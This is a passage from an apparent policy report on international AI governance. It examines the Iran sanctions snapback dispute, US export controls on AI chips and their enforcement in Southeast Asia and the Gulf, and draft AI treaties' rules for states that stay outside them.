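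Iran, Russia and China made three main objections. First, the Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) argued that the E3 had bypassed the JCPOA's dispute procedure, and a legal paper circulated by the United Nations (2025) also argued that states had to exhaust this procedure first. The E3 answered that they had started it in January 2020 and that it had failed. Second, Iran argued that the E3 lacked standing because they had broken the deal themselves. The E3 and the EU had failed to protect trade with Iran after 2018, and in October 2023 they kept sanctions that the JCPOA had scheduled them to lift. Third, China argued that the American exit had caused the crisis and left Iran with "no choice but to scale back its compliance".

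The third objection was that, if the notification was invalid, Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and all UN sanctions ended for good. Russia's ambassador said, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback," according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*.

The E3 have the better argument on the text, since paragraph 11 requires very little and they never left the JCPOA. The objection about their own conduct is more serious than they admitted. International courts have sometimes held that a state cannot claim rights under an arrangement it has disowned, and the E3 used similar reasoning against Washington in 2020. But keeping some sanctions in place in response to Iranian breaches falls far short of quitting the deal. No court has ruled on the question, and neither side can force the other into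 court.

### Sanctions that only some states apply

The EU and Britain restored their own sanctions within days. In June 2026 eight Western and Arab states, including Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates, called on every UN member to do the same, according to Arab News' *Arab, Western powers sound alarm over Iran nuclear stockpile* (2026). China and Russia do not consider themselves bound. VOA reported that the United States accuses Russia of violating the restored arms rules by supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026.

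Snapback revived the sanctions committee and its panel of experts, but both work by consensus. In April 2026 China and Russia opposed an American request to update the sanctions list and rejected the candidates for the panel, according to Security Council Report's *June 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). The dispute then affected other committees, because Council members settle the chairs of all their committees as a package, and China and Russia would not accept one that included the Iran committee. Security Council Report's *July 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026) calls the resulting gap the longest period without chairs since the Council began recording them in 1979. During it, committees on Libya, Haiti and South Sudan did little more than urgent business.

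The panel's mandate needed renewing that September. Russia or China could block the renewal with a veto, which they could not do with snapback.

| Date | Proposal | For | Against | Abstained | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 August 2020 | Extend the arms embargo | 2 | 2 | 11 | Failed |
| 19 September 2025 | Continue sanctions relief | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed, so sanctions returned |
| 26 September 2025 | Extend the deal for six months | 4 | 9 | 2 | Failed |
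| 17 September 2026 | Renew the expert panel | 11 | 2 | 2 | Vetoed |

The panel had never met, because the Council could not agree on its members. *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that France was considering a monitoring team outside the Council, like the one that replaced the UN's experts on North Korea after a Russian veto in 2024. *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions* (Massoud, 2026) reports that the United States was seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions two weeks after the Iran vote.

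Lifting the sanctions again would also be difficult. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in mid-June 2026 to end their war, but the divided Council would have to approve the economic relief Iran wanted, as Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal as ‘snapback’ divide clouds path* (2026) pointed out. The old resolutions contain no reverse vote for removing sanctions, so any one of the United States, Britain and France could veto their removal.

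### What an AI agreement could take back

Suppose a state accepted limits on AI training in exchange for advanced chips and access to foreign markets, and later broke the limits. How much a snapback could recover would depend on the kind of relief:

| Relief | What snapback could stop | What the state would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Later deliveries, repairs and software updates | The chips already delivered |
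| Rented computing power abroad | Access, within hours | The models it had already trained |
| Sales of AI services abroad | Future income | Past income and the staff it paid for |
| Chipmaking machines | Later deliveries and servicing | Machines that would run until they needed parts |
| Technical cooperation | Further exchanges | Everything its engineers had learned |

Iran's case was similar. The E3 warned in 2021 that Iran was gaining knowledge of advanced centrifuges that it could not unlearn, and the 2025 sanctions did not remove that knowledge. But Iran depended on selling oil, which snapback and secondary sanctions could interrupt at any time. A state that has received 100,000 chips depends much less on the seller. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could in about seven hours exceed 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in one draft treaty.

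Renting out computing power would therefore suit the seller best, because the chips never leave its control. The buyer would prefer delivered chips, partly because they are hard to take back. China watched European companies abandon Iran while Iran was still keeping its promises, and it would have good reason to fear the same treatment after opening its data centres to inspectors. As a compromise, the seller might deliver enough chips early to make compliance worthwhile, then rent out the rest or send them in monthly instalments.

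The promise of relief would also have to come from whoever could block it. The Netherlands might promise to let ASML sell chipmaking machines to China, but ASML depends on light sources built in San Diego. If Washington objected, ASML would be in much the same position as Airbus, and an EU blocking law would probably not help it. China would need an American promise that covered foreign suppliers too. Even then, it would be vulnerable if a later president withdrew. Iran had the same problem, because Resolution 2231 gave it no way to penalize the United States for leaving the deal. Algeria's 1981 arrangement, with money in escrow, offered better protection for a single exchange, though not for years of trade.

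### Thirty days

The JCPOA's negotiators set its limits so that Iran would need about a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. The full 65-day process for restoring sanctions fit within that year. An AI violation may leave less time to respond, depending on what the violator already has.

If inspectors caught a state starting to build a forbidden data centre, 65 days would be fast enough to restore sanctions, because the fastest construction in Finke's figures took about four months. But 65 days would be too long if the state already had the chips. The 100,000 chips in the example above could complete a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about 29 days, before the sanctions returned.

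The relief also continued during Resolution 2231's 30 days. A chip buyer would use that month to bring forward every delivery it could. An AI agreement should instead pause deliveries and rented access on the day of the notification, and let the vote decide whether they resume. The vote could also come much sooner, since the Security Council can meet within hours. But a faster trigger would be easier to abuse. If one government's complaint were enough, as in the Iran deal, the United States could report an invented breach in the middle of a trade dispute and stop China's chips at once. Requiring a finding by inspectors as well would make this harder, provided they could reach one quickly.

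The main delay in Iran's case was the more than six years between Iran's first breaches and the E3's notification, which a shorter clock would not have reduced. The E3 hesitated partly because snapback was all or nothing. It would restore every UN sanction and probably end what was left of the deal, and Iranian officials warned that Iran might leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Governments would be more likely to act promptly if they could withdraw relief in steps, for example by halving the next chip delivery after a first violation of an AI agreement.

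### Two vetoes

The Council can bind absent states to an AI agreement only if the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France all allow it. It therefore could not impose limits on the United States or China, the two leading AI powers, against their will. A reverse vote would not get round this, because the Council would first have to adopt the resolution that created it. The United States and China would each have to agree in advance to restrictions on themselves that they could not later block. When Russia accepted such a rule in 2015, it applied to sanctions on Iran.

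The Council would be more useful if Washington and Beijing had already agreed and wanted to bind everyone else. They could propose a resolution like 1540 that required every state to license large training runs, secure dangerous models against theft, and prevent non-state actors from conducting such runs or obtaining such models. A snapback clause could apply to third states that received chips in return for accepting inspections. If one of them cheated, every UN member would have to stop supplying it, including members that had never joined the AI agreement. Taiwan would need a separate arrangement because it is not a UN member, so Article 25 does not oblige it to carry out the Council's decisions.

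Such a resolution would still need nine votes from a Council on which most members have no frontier AI company. Those members could fairly ask why two countries racing each other should write rules for the rest, and Pakistan's 2004 objection would apply more strongly. The Council would also have to describe AI training as a threat to peace. It has wide discretion to do so, but the American government currently opposes global regulation of AI.

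The drafters would also need to protect monitoring from the kind of dispute that stopped it in Iran. Snapback restored the sanctions automatically but left the experts dependent on consensus and an annual vote. An AI resolution could let the Secretary-General appoint inspectors without the Council's approval and keep their mandate in force until the Council voted to end it. A permanent member protecting a violator could not then veto the inspectors' appointment or renewal, though it could still refuse to let them into its own territory.

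## AI chips sold through third countries

Since October 2022, the United States has used its own export law to control who may use the most advanced AI chips abroad, rather than wait for a Security Council resolution that China could veto. The law applies to factories in Taiwan, equipment makers in the Netherlands and Japan, and data centres in Malaysia and the Gulf. No AI treaty obliges them to comply, and they mostly do so because they want American technology or fear losing it.

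### How a licence reaches a foreign buyer

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chip exports need a licence. The exporter is easy to bind, since Nvidia is an American company and anyone who wilfully ships controlled chips without a licence can go to prison for up to 20 years.

American rules also apply after a chip is sold. If a company in Singapore resells a controlled Nvidia chip to a buyer in China, it needs an American licence for the re-export, even though neither company is American. The rules also cover chips that never enter the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a foreign-made item is subject to American jurisdiction if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment, as practically every advanced chip factory does. For AI chips, the rule covers items "destined to any location worldwide",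 according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule*.

Other governments have not always accepted this reach. In 1982 President Reagan banned European companies from supplying American-designed equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain and France ordered their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban about five months later. Foreign companies have more reason to obey the chip rules, because few can get comparable chips elsewhere. BIS can also put a company on its Entity List, and suppliers then need a licence to sell it controlled goods.

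A licence can carry conditions that the buyer accepts in order to get the chips, such as screening its own customers or admitting inspectors. Inspectors also need the host government's consent, so Washington sometimes wants a promise from that government too. A 2024 programme let approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each order. The host country had to assure the US government that the technology would be "safe and secure", according to Export Compliance Daily (2024). Such an assurance is the closest thing in the American system to the side agreements that European states signed in 1987.

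### What the Netherlands and Japan kept for themselves

The October 2022 controls also covered chipmaking machines, but at first they mainly bound American suppliers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research. Chinese factories could buy from ASML in the Netherlands or Tokyo Electron in Japan instead. In 2019 the United States had persuaded the Dutch government not to renew ASML's licence to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. After the 2022 controls, it wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict older equipment too.

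The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023 but never published it. The US government could have tried to block many of the sales itself, because ASML's machines contain American parts, but it preferred its allies to act under their own laws. Japan began requiring licences for 23 types of equipment on 23 July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced immersion lithography machines on 1 September.

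Neither country's rule names China. Each government decides on its own licences and can change its list, and neither has made a public commitment to Washington about how it will decide. Both governments also resisted American pressure to stop their companies from servicing machines already in China.

The Dutch government acted to keep this independence. In October 2023 the United States began requiring US licenses for sales of two older models of ASML lithography machine to advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands added the same two models to its own control list, which kept the restriction in place but was meant to have ASML apply to The Hague instead of Washington.

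In return, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024), which extended American jurisdiction to more foreign-made chip equipment, exempted equipment from a group of partner countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. A government can therefore keep Washington from restricting its companies by restricting them itself. But the exemption is part of an American regulation, so Washington can remove it without asking Japan or the Netherlands.

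The allies' controls also left a lot of trade unrestricted. China accounted for about 36% of ASML's sales in 2024, as Chinese factories bought the machines that were still allowed.

### Three groups of countries, for four months

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration tried to cover the whole world with one rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups:

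| Group | Access to advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan | Almost no limits for companies based there |
| About 120 other countries, including India, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates | A national cap worth about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years, with more for approved companies |
| About two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China | Almost none |

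The rule eased its limits for governments and companies that accepted certain conditions. A government in the middle group could double its national cap by agreeing with Washington to match American export controls and security standards. A large American cloud company could get a general approval to build abroad if it kept at least half its computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-group country. The rule also imposed the first export controls on model weights.

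Many governments in the middle group felt insulted. The group included 17 EU members, while the other ten were in the top group, though all 27 share a single market. Exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

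No other state had a legal say in the withdrawal, because the bargains had never been concluded with anyone. BIS did not formally remove the rule until November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that exporters were unsure which parts of the rule still applied in the 18 months between the withdrawal and the formal removal.

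### The Gulf deals

The administration preferred to bargain with one country at a time. On 15 May 2025, two days after it dropped the rule, President Trump announced plans in Abu Dhabi for a very large AI campus with the United Arab Emirates. The UAE promised to align its national security regulations with American ones, including protections against diversion, and to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. In return, the United States reportedly agreed in outline to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. About a fifth would go to the Emirati company G42 and the rest to American companies operating in the UAE.

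G42 had already given assurances of its own. It removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its systems before Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in 2024. The two companies backed the investment with a binding assurance agreement worked out with both governments.

Washington took months to issue the first licences under the 2025 deal, and they went to American operators. In November 2025 it allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements that it did not publish in full. Washington probably gets more control from having American companies run most of the chips than from any promise about re-export, because it can give those companies orders directly.

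The UAE got less certainty. It had made commitments on investment and security, but each shipment still depended on an American licence.

### Selling the H200 to China

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved buyers in China. The H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far better than anything it had recently been allowed to sell there. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published on 15 January, set the terms. BIS would judge applications case by case instead of starting from a presumption of refusal, and the exporter had to show that several conditions were met:

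- Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau could not exceed 50% of the amount sold for use in the United States.
- The exports could not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test every shipment before export, to confirm that the chips performed as declared.
- The Chinese buyer had to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access.

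Buyers also had to certify that the chips were not for military use. The US government would take 25% of the proceeds through an import tariff, charged when the chips came through the United States for testing.

All the promises were between companies and the US government. China's government made none and did not have to let its companies buy the chips. By mid-May 2026, Washington had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but Nvidia had not shipped any to them, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Beijing had been discouraging purchases.

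The laboratory check is unusual, and an AI treaty could copy it because it happens before delivery, on the seller's territory, and needs no inspector in China. It can confirm what the chips are and how many there are, but not what the buyer does with them, so Washington would be relying on the buyer's own screening for that.

### The rule of November 2026

Until late 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could usually rent one. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export. A Malaysian data centre that had obtained its chips properly could therefore sell time on them to a company in Shanghai without breaking American law, as long as no other restriction applied.

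The Bureau of Industry and Security changed this with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public can comment.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2026 | BIS files the rule for public inspection |
| 19 November 2026 | The rule takes effect on publication |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
| 17 February 2027 | The 90 days end for data centres that were already serving Chinese companies to get a licence |

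Exporting advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferring them within one of those countries, now requires a licence. BIS says these countries carry a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, and the Commerce Secretary can add others. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. A Malaysian competitor of Google would therefore need a licence to bring in chips that Google could bring in under the exemption.

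The other main part concerns who uses the chips, and it applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. This includes companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries, such as a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS will consider applications case by case and exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

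The control also covers later changes of use. If a data centre that bought its chips for local customers starts renting a significant amount of computing power to Chinese customers, its owner or operator then needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the company now holding the chips had no part in the original sale. The requirement can therefore apply to a company that never made any commitment to the US government.

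"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, that many chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under six weeks but would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶. The threshold therefore allows a company to train small models and answer customers' questions, but rules out a frontier training run. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, but a Chinese company could rent below the threshold from several unconnected operators.

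In the rule, Commerce also says it will watch for countries that "tolerate evasion" and may restrict imports from them, tighten their access to chips or lower their standing in the American export control system. This goes further than asking a host government for assurances, because a government that has accepted no duty could lose trade for failing to enforce American law.

### What the host governments said

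Singapore answered within a day. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that the country does not enforce other countries' export controls but will act against businesses that use Singapore to get round them (Tham, 2026, *S'pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). Singapore would also facilitate American checks on its territory. On 17 November the two governments agreed to work on practical arrangements for Singapore users to keep "trusted access" to American technology.

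Wong was less worried about chips that are sold through Singapore but never physically enter it. In 2025 figures, Singapore accounted for 22% of Nvidia's chip revenue, but only 1% of the chips were used there. Companies often place orders through Singapore and have the goods sent elsewhere. The gap alone is therefore weak evidence of smuggling, but it shows that sales records are an unreliable guide to where chips are.

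Malaysia has more to lose because it has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data centres should comply with the new rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also said Malaysia had received no evidence that tenants there had re-exported chips in breach of the rules. Malaysia introduced its own permit requirement in July 2025 for exports and transshipments of American AI chips.

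By 1 December Johari was complaining that Malaysia could not enforce controls without knowing who was importing the chips. He asked Washington to "give us a list" of Nvidia's customers, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). This is a basic weakness in the arrangement, because Nvidia knows its direct buyers and must report some of them to Washington, but Malaysia, whose customs officers could stop a shipment, does not have the records.

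The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop Chinese or other companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). It is unclear exactly what he had accepted, because he described a condition that chips American companies produce in Malaysia could be exported only to the United States, whereas the November rule is mostly about chips arriving in Malaysia and who uses them there.

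Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil appear to have said less in public. None of the five governments is known to have signed an agreement with Washington on carrying out the rule.

### How the chips got through

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have taken to China. Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security in 2025, put the 2024 total between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because they had to work from scattered reports and indirect evidence. If those 140,000 chips were all H100s in a single cluster, they could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks, but smuggled chips are usually spread among many buyers.

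Court cases give a better idea of the methods:

- In November 2025 American prosecutors charged four people with sending Nvidia chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. They said the group had used a sham property company in Florida to buy them.
- In a Texas case announced in December 2025, a company and its owner admitted to a scheme to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said others in the same network had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.
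- In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro. They alleged that the group sold servers to a Southeast Asian company that passed them on to China, and set out dummy servers for inspectors to find.

In February 2025, Singapore charged three men with fraud under its own law for allegedly lying to suppliers about where servers worth about $390 million would end up. Such a charge is a useful workaround for a state that does not enforce foreign export controls, because lying to a supplier is a crime in Singapore regardless of US export rules.

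Orders placed through other companies may have supplied restricted buyers with more chips than smuggling did. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in 2025 that TSMC made more than two million processor dies that apparently reached Huawei after another Chinese company ordered them. TSMC was supposed to refuse such orders, but it could do so only if it knew who was behind them. BIS has since told chip factories to presume that an advanced design needs a licence unless they can establish otherwise. The November rule narrowed the ways designers in restricted countries can overcome that presumption.

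The case of Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, shows how long it can take to act on a suspicion. Megaspeed had reportedly made about $12 billion in deals with Nvidia (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). American investigators opened an inquiry in 2024 into whether it was passing chips to buyers in China. They asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist*). Also in June, American officials checked goods and documents at Megaspeed's site with Singapore's help.

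BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List only in November 2026, more than two years after some of the events under investigation may have begun. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion in the listing rule but did not say that diversion had happened. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Singapore's police found insufficient evidence of offences relating to the company. The US government can blacklist a company on suspicion because it is only refusing to license future sales. An inspectorate that had to find a treaty violation would need much stronger evidence.

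Since November 2023 a Chinese company's subsidiary abroad has needed the same licence as its parent to buy controlled chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (May 2026) restated this rule, which suggests that some exporters had doubted it. But both the parent and the subsidiary could lawfully rent computing power. In 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that a Shanghai company had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre owned by an Indonesian telecoms company. It also described Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, trained a model on rented servers and took the results home.

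The November rule should stop large arrangements of this kind if operators know who their customers are. BIS also suggested that some earlier rentals were already unlawful, a position Morrison Foerster calls contestable. An operator that relied on the 2009 and 2014 opinions would have good reason to object.

### Whether the controls have slowed China

The controls still have some effect despite the leaks. Chinese companies would not need smuggling and rental schemes if they could buy the chips they wanted, and chips obtained that way cost more and come with less support. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip embargo rather than money. Nvidia was making millions of AI chips in 2025, while Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress that June that Huawei could make at most 200,000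 that year.

The equipment controls have probably had the most effect. An extreme-ultraviolet machine is the size of a bus and needs constant attention from ASML's engineers, so it would be very hard to smuggle one in and run it secretly. Without these machines, Chinese factories have had to make advanced chips by slower and more wasteful methods. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a working prototype of the light source and machine, but it had not yet made usable chips. People close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that. The controls may therefore have given Washington about a decade, counting from 2019, before China can make chips with its own machines.

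It is harder to say how much this has held back Chinese AI models. Finke puts the average American lead at about seven months. That is a small lead after four years of restrictions, although it might have been smaller or absent without them. China released strong models throughout the period, partly by using its chips more efficiently. The controls also gave Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed home market, which they might not otherwise have had. Beijing's reluctance to let companies buy the H200 suggests that it values that market more than a quick supply of better chips.

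Estimating the size of the effect would be pointless without knowing how many chips leaked, but it seems fairly clear that export controls leave China with less computing power, though with a stronger chip industry later.

### Conditions that one government can change

The US government has often changed its conditions. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that selling the weaker H20 chip to China would require a licence. It then abandoned the three-group system, and in July it said it would grant the H20 licences. In December it allowed sales of the H200, and eleven months later it restricted rentals worldwide with three days' notice.

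Another reversal affected companies in third countries more directly. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed company, wherever they were. BIS then suspended the rule from 10 November 2025 until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of the trade truce with China. Governments that had been told to take these ownership links seriously had no part in that agreement.

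A defender of the system could reply that this speed is useful. Chips improve every year and smugglers adapt within months, whereas changing a treaty can take years. If the United States had needed the consent of all five countries to close the rental gap, the gap would probably still be open. Unilateral rules also prevent any one country from blocking them by refusing to sign.

But the same flexibility makes the system a poor basis for anyone else's long-term commitments. BIS can suspend or revoke a licence. If Malaysia spent money on inspectors and turned away Chinese investors, it would have no right to any chips in return. It also has nothing comparable to the veto over rule changes that the European missile hosts got in 1987. A government in this position has reason to keep its other customers and cooperate just enough to avoid punishment.

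Washington could fix some of this without a multilateral treaty. It could sign a side agreement with each main host, offering import records, a place on inspections, several months' notice of new restrictions, and a promised supply of chips for as long as the host kept its side. In return, the host would write the controls into its own law and let American officials check sites on agreed terms. Singapore's talks on trusted access might lead to something similar. Washington would lose some of its freedom to act in three days, so the agreement would probably need an emergency clause, and hosts would worry about how often Washington used it.

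The US export controls are meant to hold China back, so it has no reason to help enforce them and an incentive to encourage host countries to ignore violations. If the US and Chinese governments agreed to limit AI training, the same customer checks and shipment records could help verify the limit, but only if they also applied to American companies. The November rule exempts American companies from the licence that would show where many of the chips in Southeast Asia are going, and relies on exporters to report those chips only to Washington.

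## Draft AI agreements and their rules for outsiders

American export controls already affect most of the absent parties in AI, but one government writes them and can change them on three days' notice. Researchers outside government have drafted treaties under which many states would agree on such rules. No government has adopted any of these drafts, but they specify what members should do when a capable state does not join.

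The two most ambitious designs would start with different countries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, California, wants the United States and China to agree first and then bring in everyone else. Under a rival proposal from 2025, middle powers would agree among themselves and then press both superpowers to join.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

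MIRI believes that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. To prevent this, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted fifteen articles that ban large training runs, gather AI chips into monitored buildings and restrict research. The text closely resembles the draft treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and both set the same limits:

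| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training run from 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Developer reports the run in advance, and inspectors may monitor it |
| Training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned |
| Cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Must be in a declared, monitored facility |

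The limit on clusters helps enforce the limits on training. The drafters estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a run that needed approval, but would struggle to complete a banned one.

The ban's threshold is well below the compute companies already use to train models. Between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. Developers could keep running these models but could not train new ones at that scale. Other proposals set widely different limits. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) sets its limit at 10²¹ FLOP, while the campaign group PauseAI chose 10²⁵, according to a review by Scholefield and colleagues.

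A fixed limit also weakens over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²¹, which 16 H100s could do in three days. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods. An outside country could undermine the agreement by publishing such methods, even if it had few chips.

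### Duties towards states that stay out

Most of the draft regulates the parties' own territory, but several articles tell them how to treat non-parties:

- Under Article I, each party must "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures by other parties to prevent superintelligence work in non-party states. A party may do nothing, but it may not get in the way.
- Under Article VI, parties start from a presumption of refusing to sell AI chips or chipmaking equipment to non-parties. They also need authorisation to sell non-parties any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or more advanced process.
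- Article VI also has inspectors follow every new AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that they cannot monitor must stop making AI chips.
- Article VIII bars parties from helping with banned research anywhere, for example by funding, hosting or teaching it.
- Article XII allows "protective actions" against anyone who is trying to build superintelligence, up to military strikes.

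The Non-Proliferation Treaty only forbids nuclear-armed parties from helping others acquire nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues wanted a stronger duty because they think a single superintelligence built by an outsider would be catastrophic for everyone.

The 28-nanometre rule covers the main processors in most phones and computers sold today, because factories have used that process since about 2011. A country that stayed out would need the treaty body's permission for a large part of its ordinary electronics trade. The Montreal Protocol's trade bans were narrower, covering a few chemicals and the products containing them.

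The draft still lets outsiders rent computing power in the parties' monitored data centres, though Scher and colleagues say that the parties could forbid this too. Allowing it probably helps the agreement because, although it gives outsiders less reason to join, it also gives them less reason to build their own data centres.

In a post about countries that stay out of the agreement, MIRI adds a ban on importing AI services from them. For states that join, it suggests access to the members' computing clusters, with technical help and shared costs for poorer ones. The founders would pay for most of the monitoring early on, when it costs most. MIRI also says that AI researchers who move to a non-party state to continue banned work should know they risk arrest. Their own government would not need the other state's consent, since governments may generally punish their citizens for what they do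 abroad. But it would have to wait for them to travel or persuade another country to hand them over.

Scher and colleagues expect a coalition led by the United States and China to attract nearly every other state. Finke also thinks every country able to host frontier development would probably sign, because the signatories would press it to. Such pressure could well work on countries that import their chips. But India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty despite decades of pressure.

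Taiwan fits badly into these rules. The draft suggests that it could declare itself bound and accept inspections, as it does for nuclear material. Until then, it would not be a party in its own right, and most of its people do not consider it part of China, which would be one. Read literally, Article VI would then create a presumption against selling chipmaking machines to Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips. Even between parties, sales of chipmaking equipment need approval from both Washington and Beijing, so China could stop ASML from supplying Taiwan's factories. An agreement with this structure would need a separate provision for Taiwan from the start.

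### Two versions of who governs

The version published with the book and the later paper differ mainly in who makes decisions:

| Question | Version published with the book | US-China version |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the executive council? | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, which may add others |
| How does the council decide? | Mostly by majority | Every member must agree |
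| Who approves a short-notice inspection? | A majority of the council | Every council member |
| Who approves a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP? | The agency, whose silence for 30 days counts as approval | American and Chinese inspectors at the site, in writing |
| Who sees what members report about their training runs? | The agency, unless it finds a violation | The United States and China |
| Who can amend the text? | All parties, if none objects | The council |

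Scher and colleagues argue that the US-China version reflects where power over AI lies and lets the agreement change quickly. Both points are reasonable given how fast the technology moves, but this version gives other states little reason to trust it. A country that joined would open its data centres to monitoring, and the technical body would pass everything it learned to two foreign intelligence services. Washington and Beijing could then rewrite the agreement without that country's consent, whereas the European missile hosts had a veto in 1987.

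International law allows states to accept future amendments in advance. UN members do so under the Charter, which two-thirds of them can amend for everyone if the five permanent members agree. Small countries might accept similar terms from the United States and China in exchange for chips. France or India would probably demand a seat on the council, and each new seat would add a veto.

The US-China version also lets either government block a short-notice inspection of its own sites, so each would have to rely on its own intelligence services to catch the other cheating. The council in the other version could order such an inspection by majority vote, but the United States and China might refuse to sign a treaty that let 13 other states outvote them.

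### Using force against a non-party

Article XII lets a party act when there is credible evidence that a state or company is developing superintelligence or about to. Outside emergencies, the party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. After that, it may sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize chips or destroy hardware by military force. The action must be necessary and proportionate and stop when the threat does. The party must also publicly explain what it is targeting and why. The other parties agree not to retaliate or treat such a strike as aggression, and the council reviews each case afterwards.

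The version published with the book states that its drafters are "not well-versed in international law", a limitation that matters most in this article.

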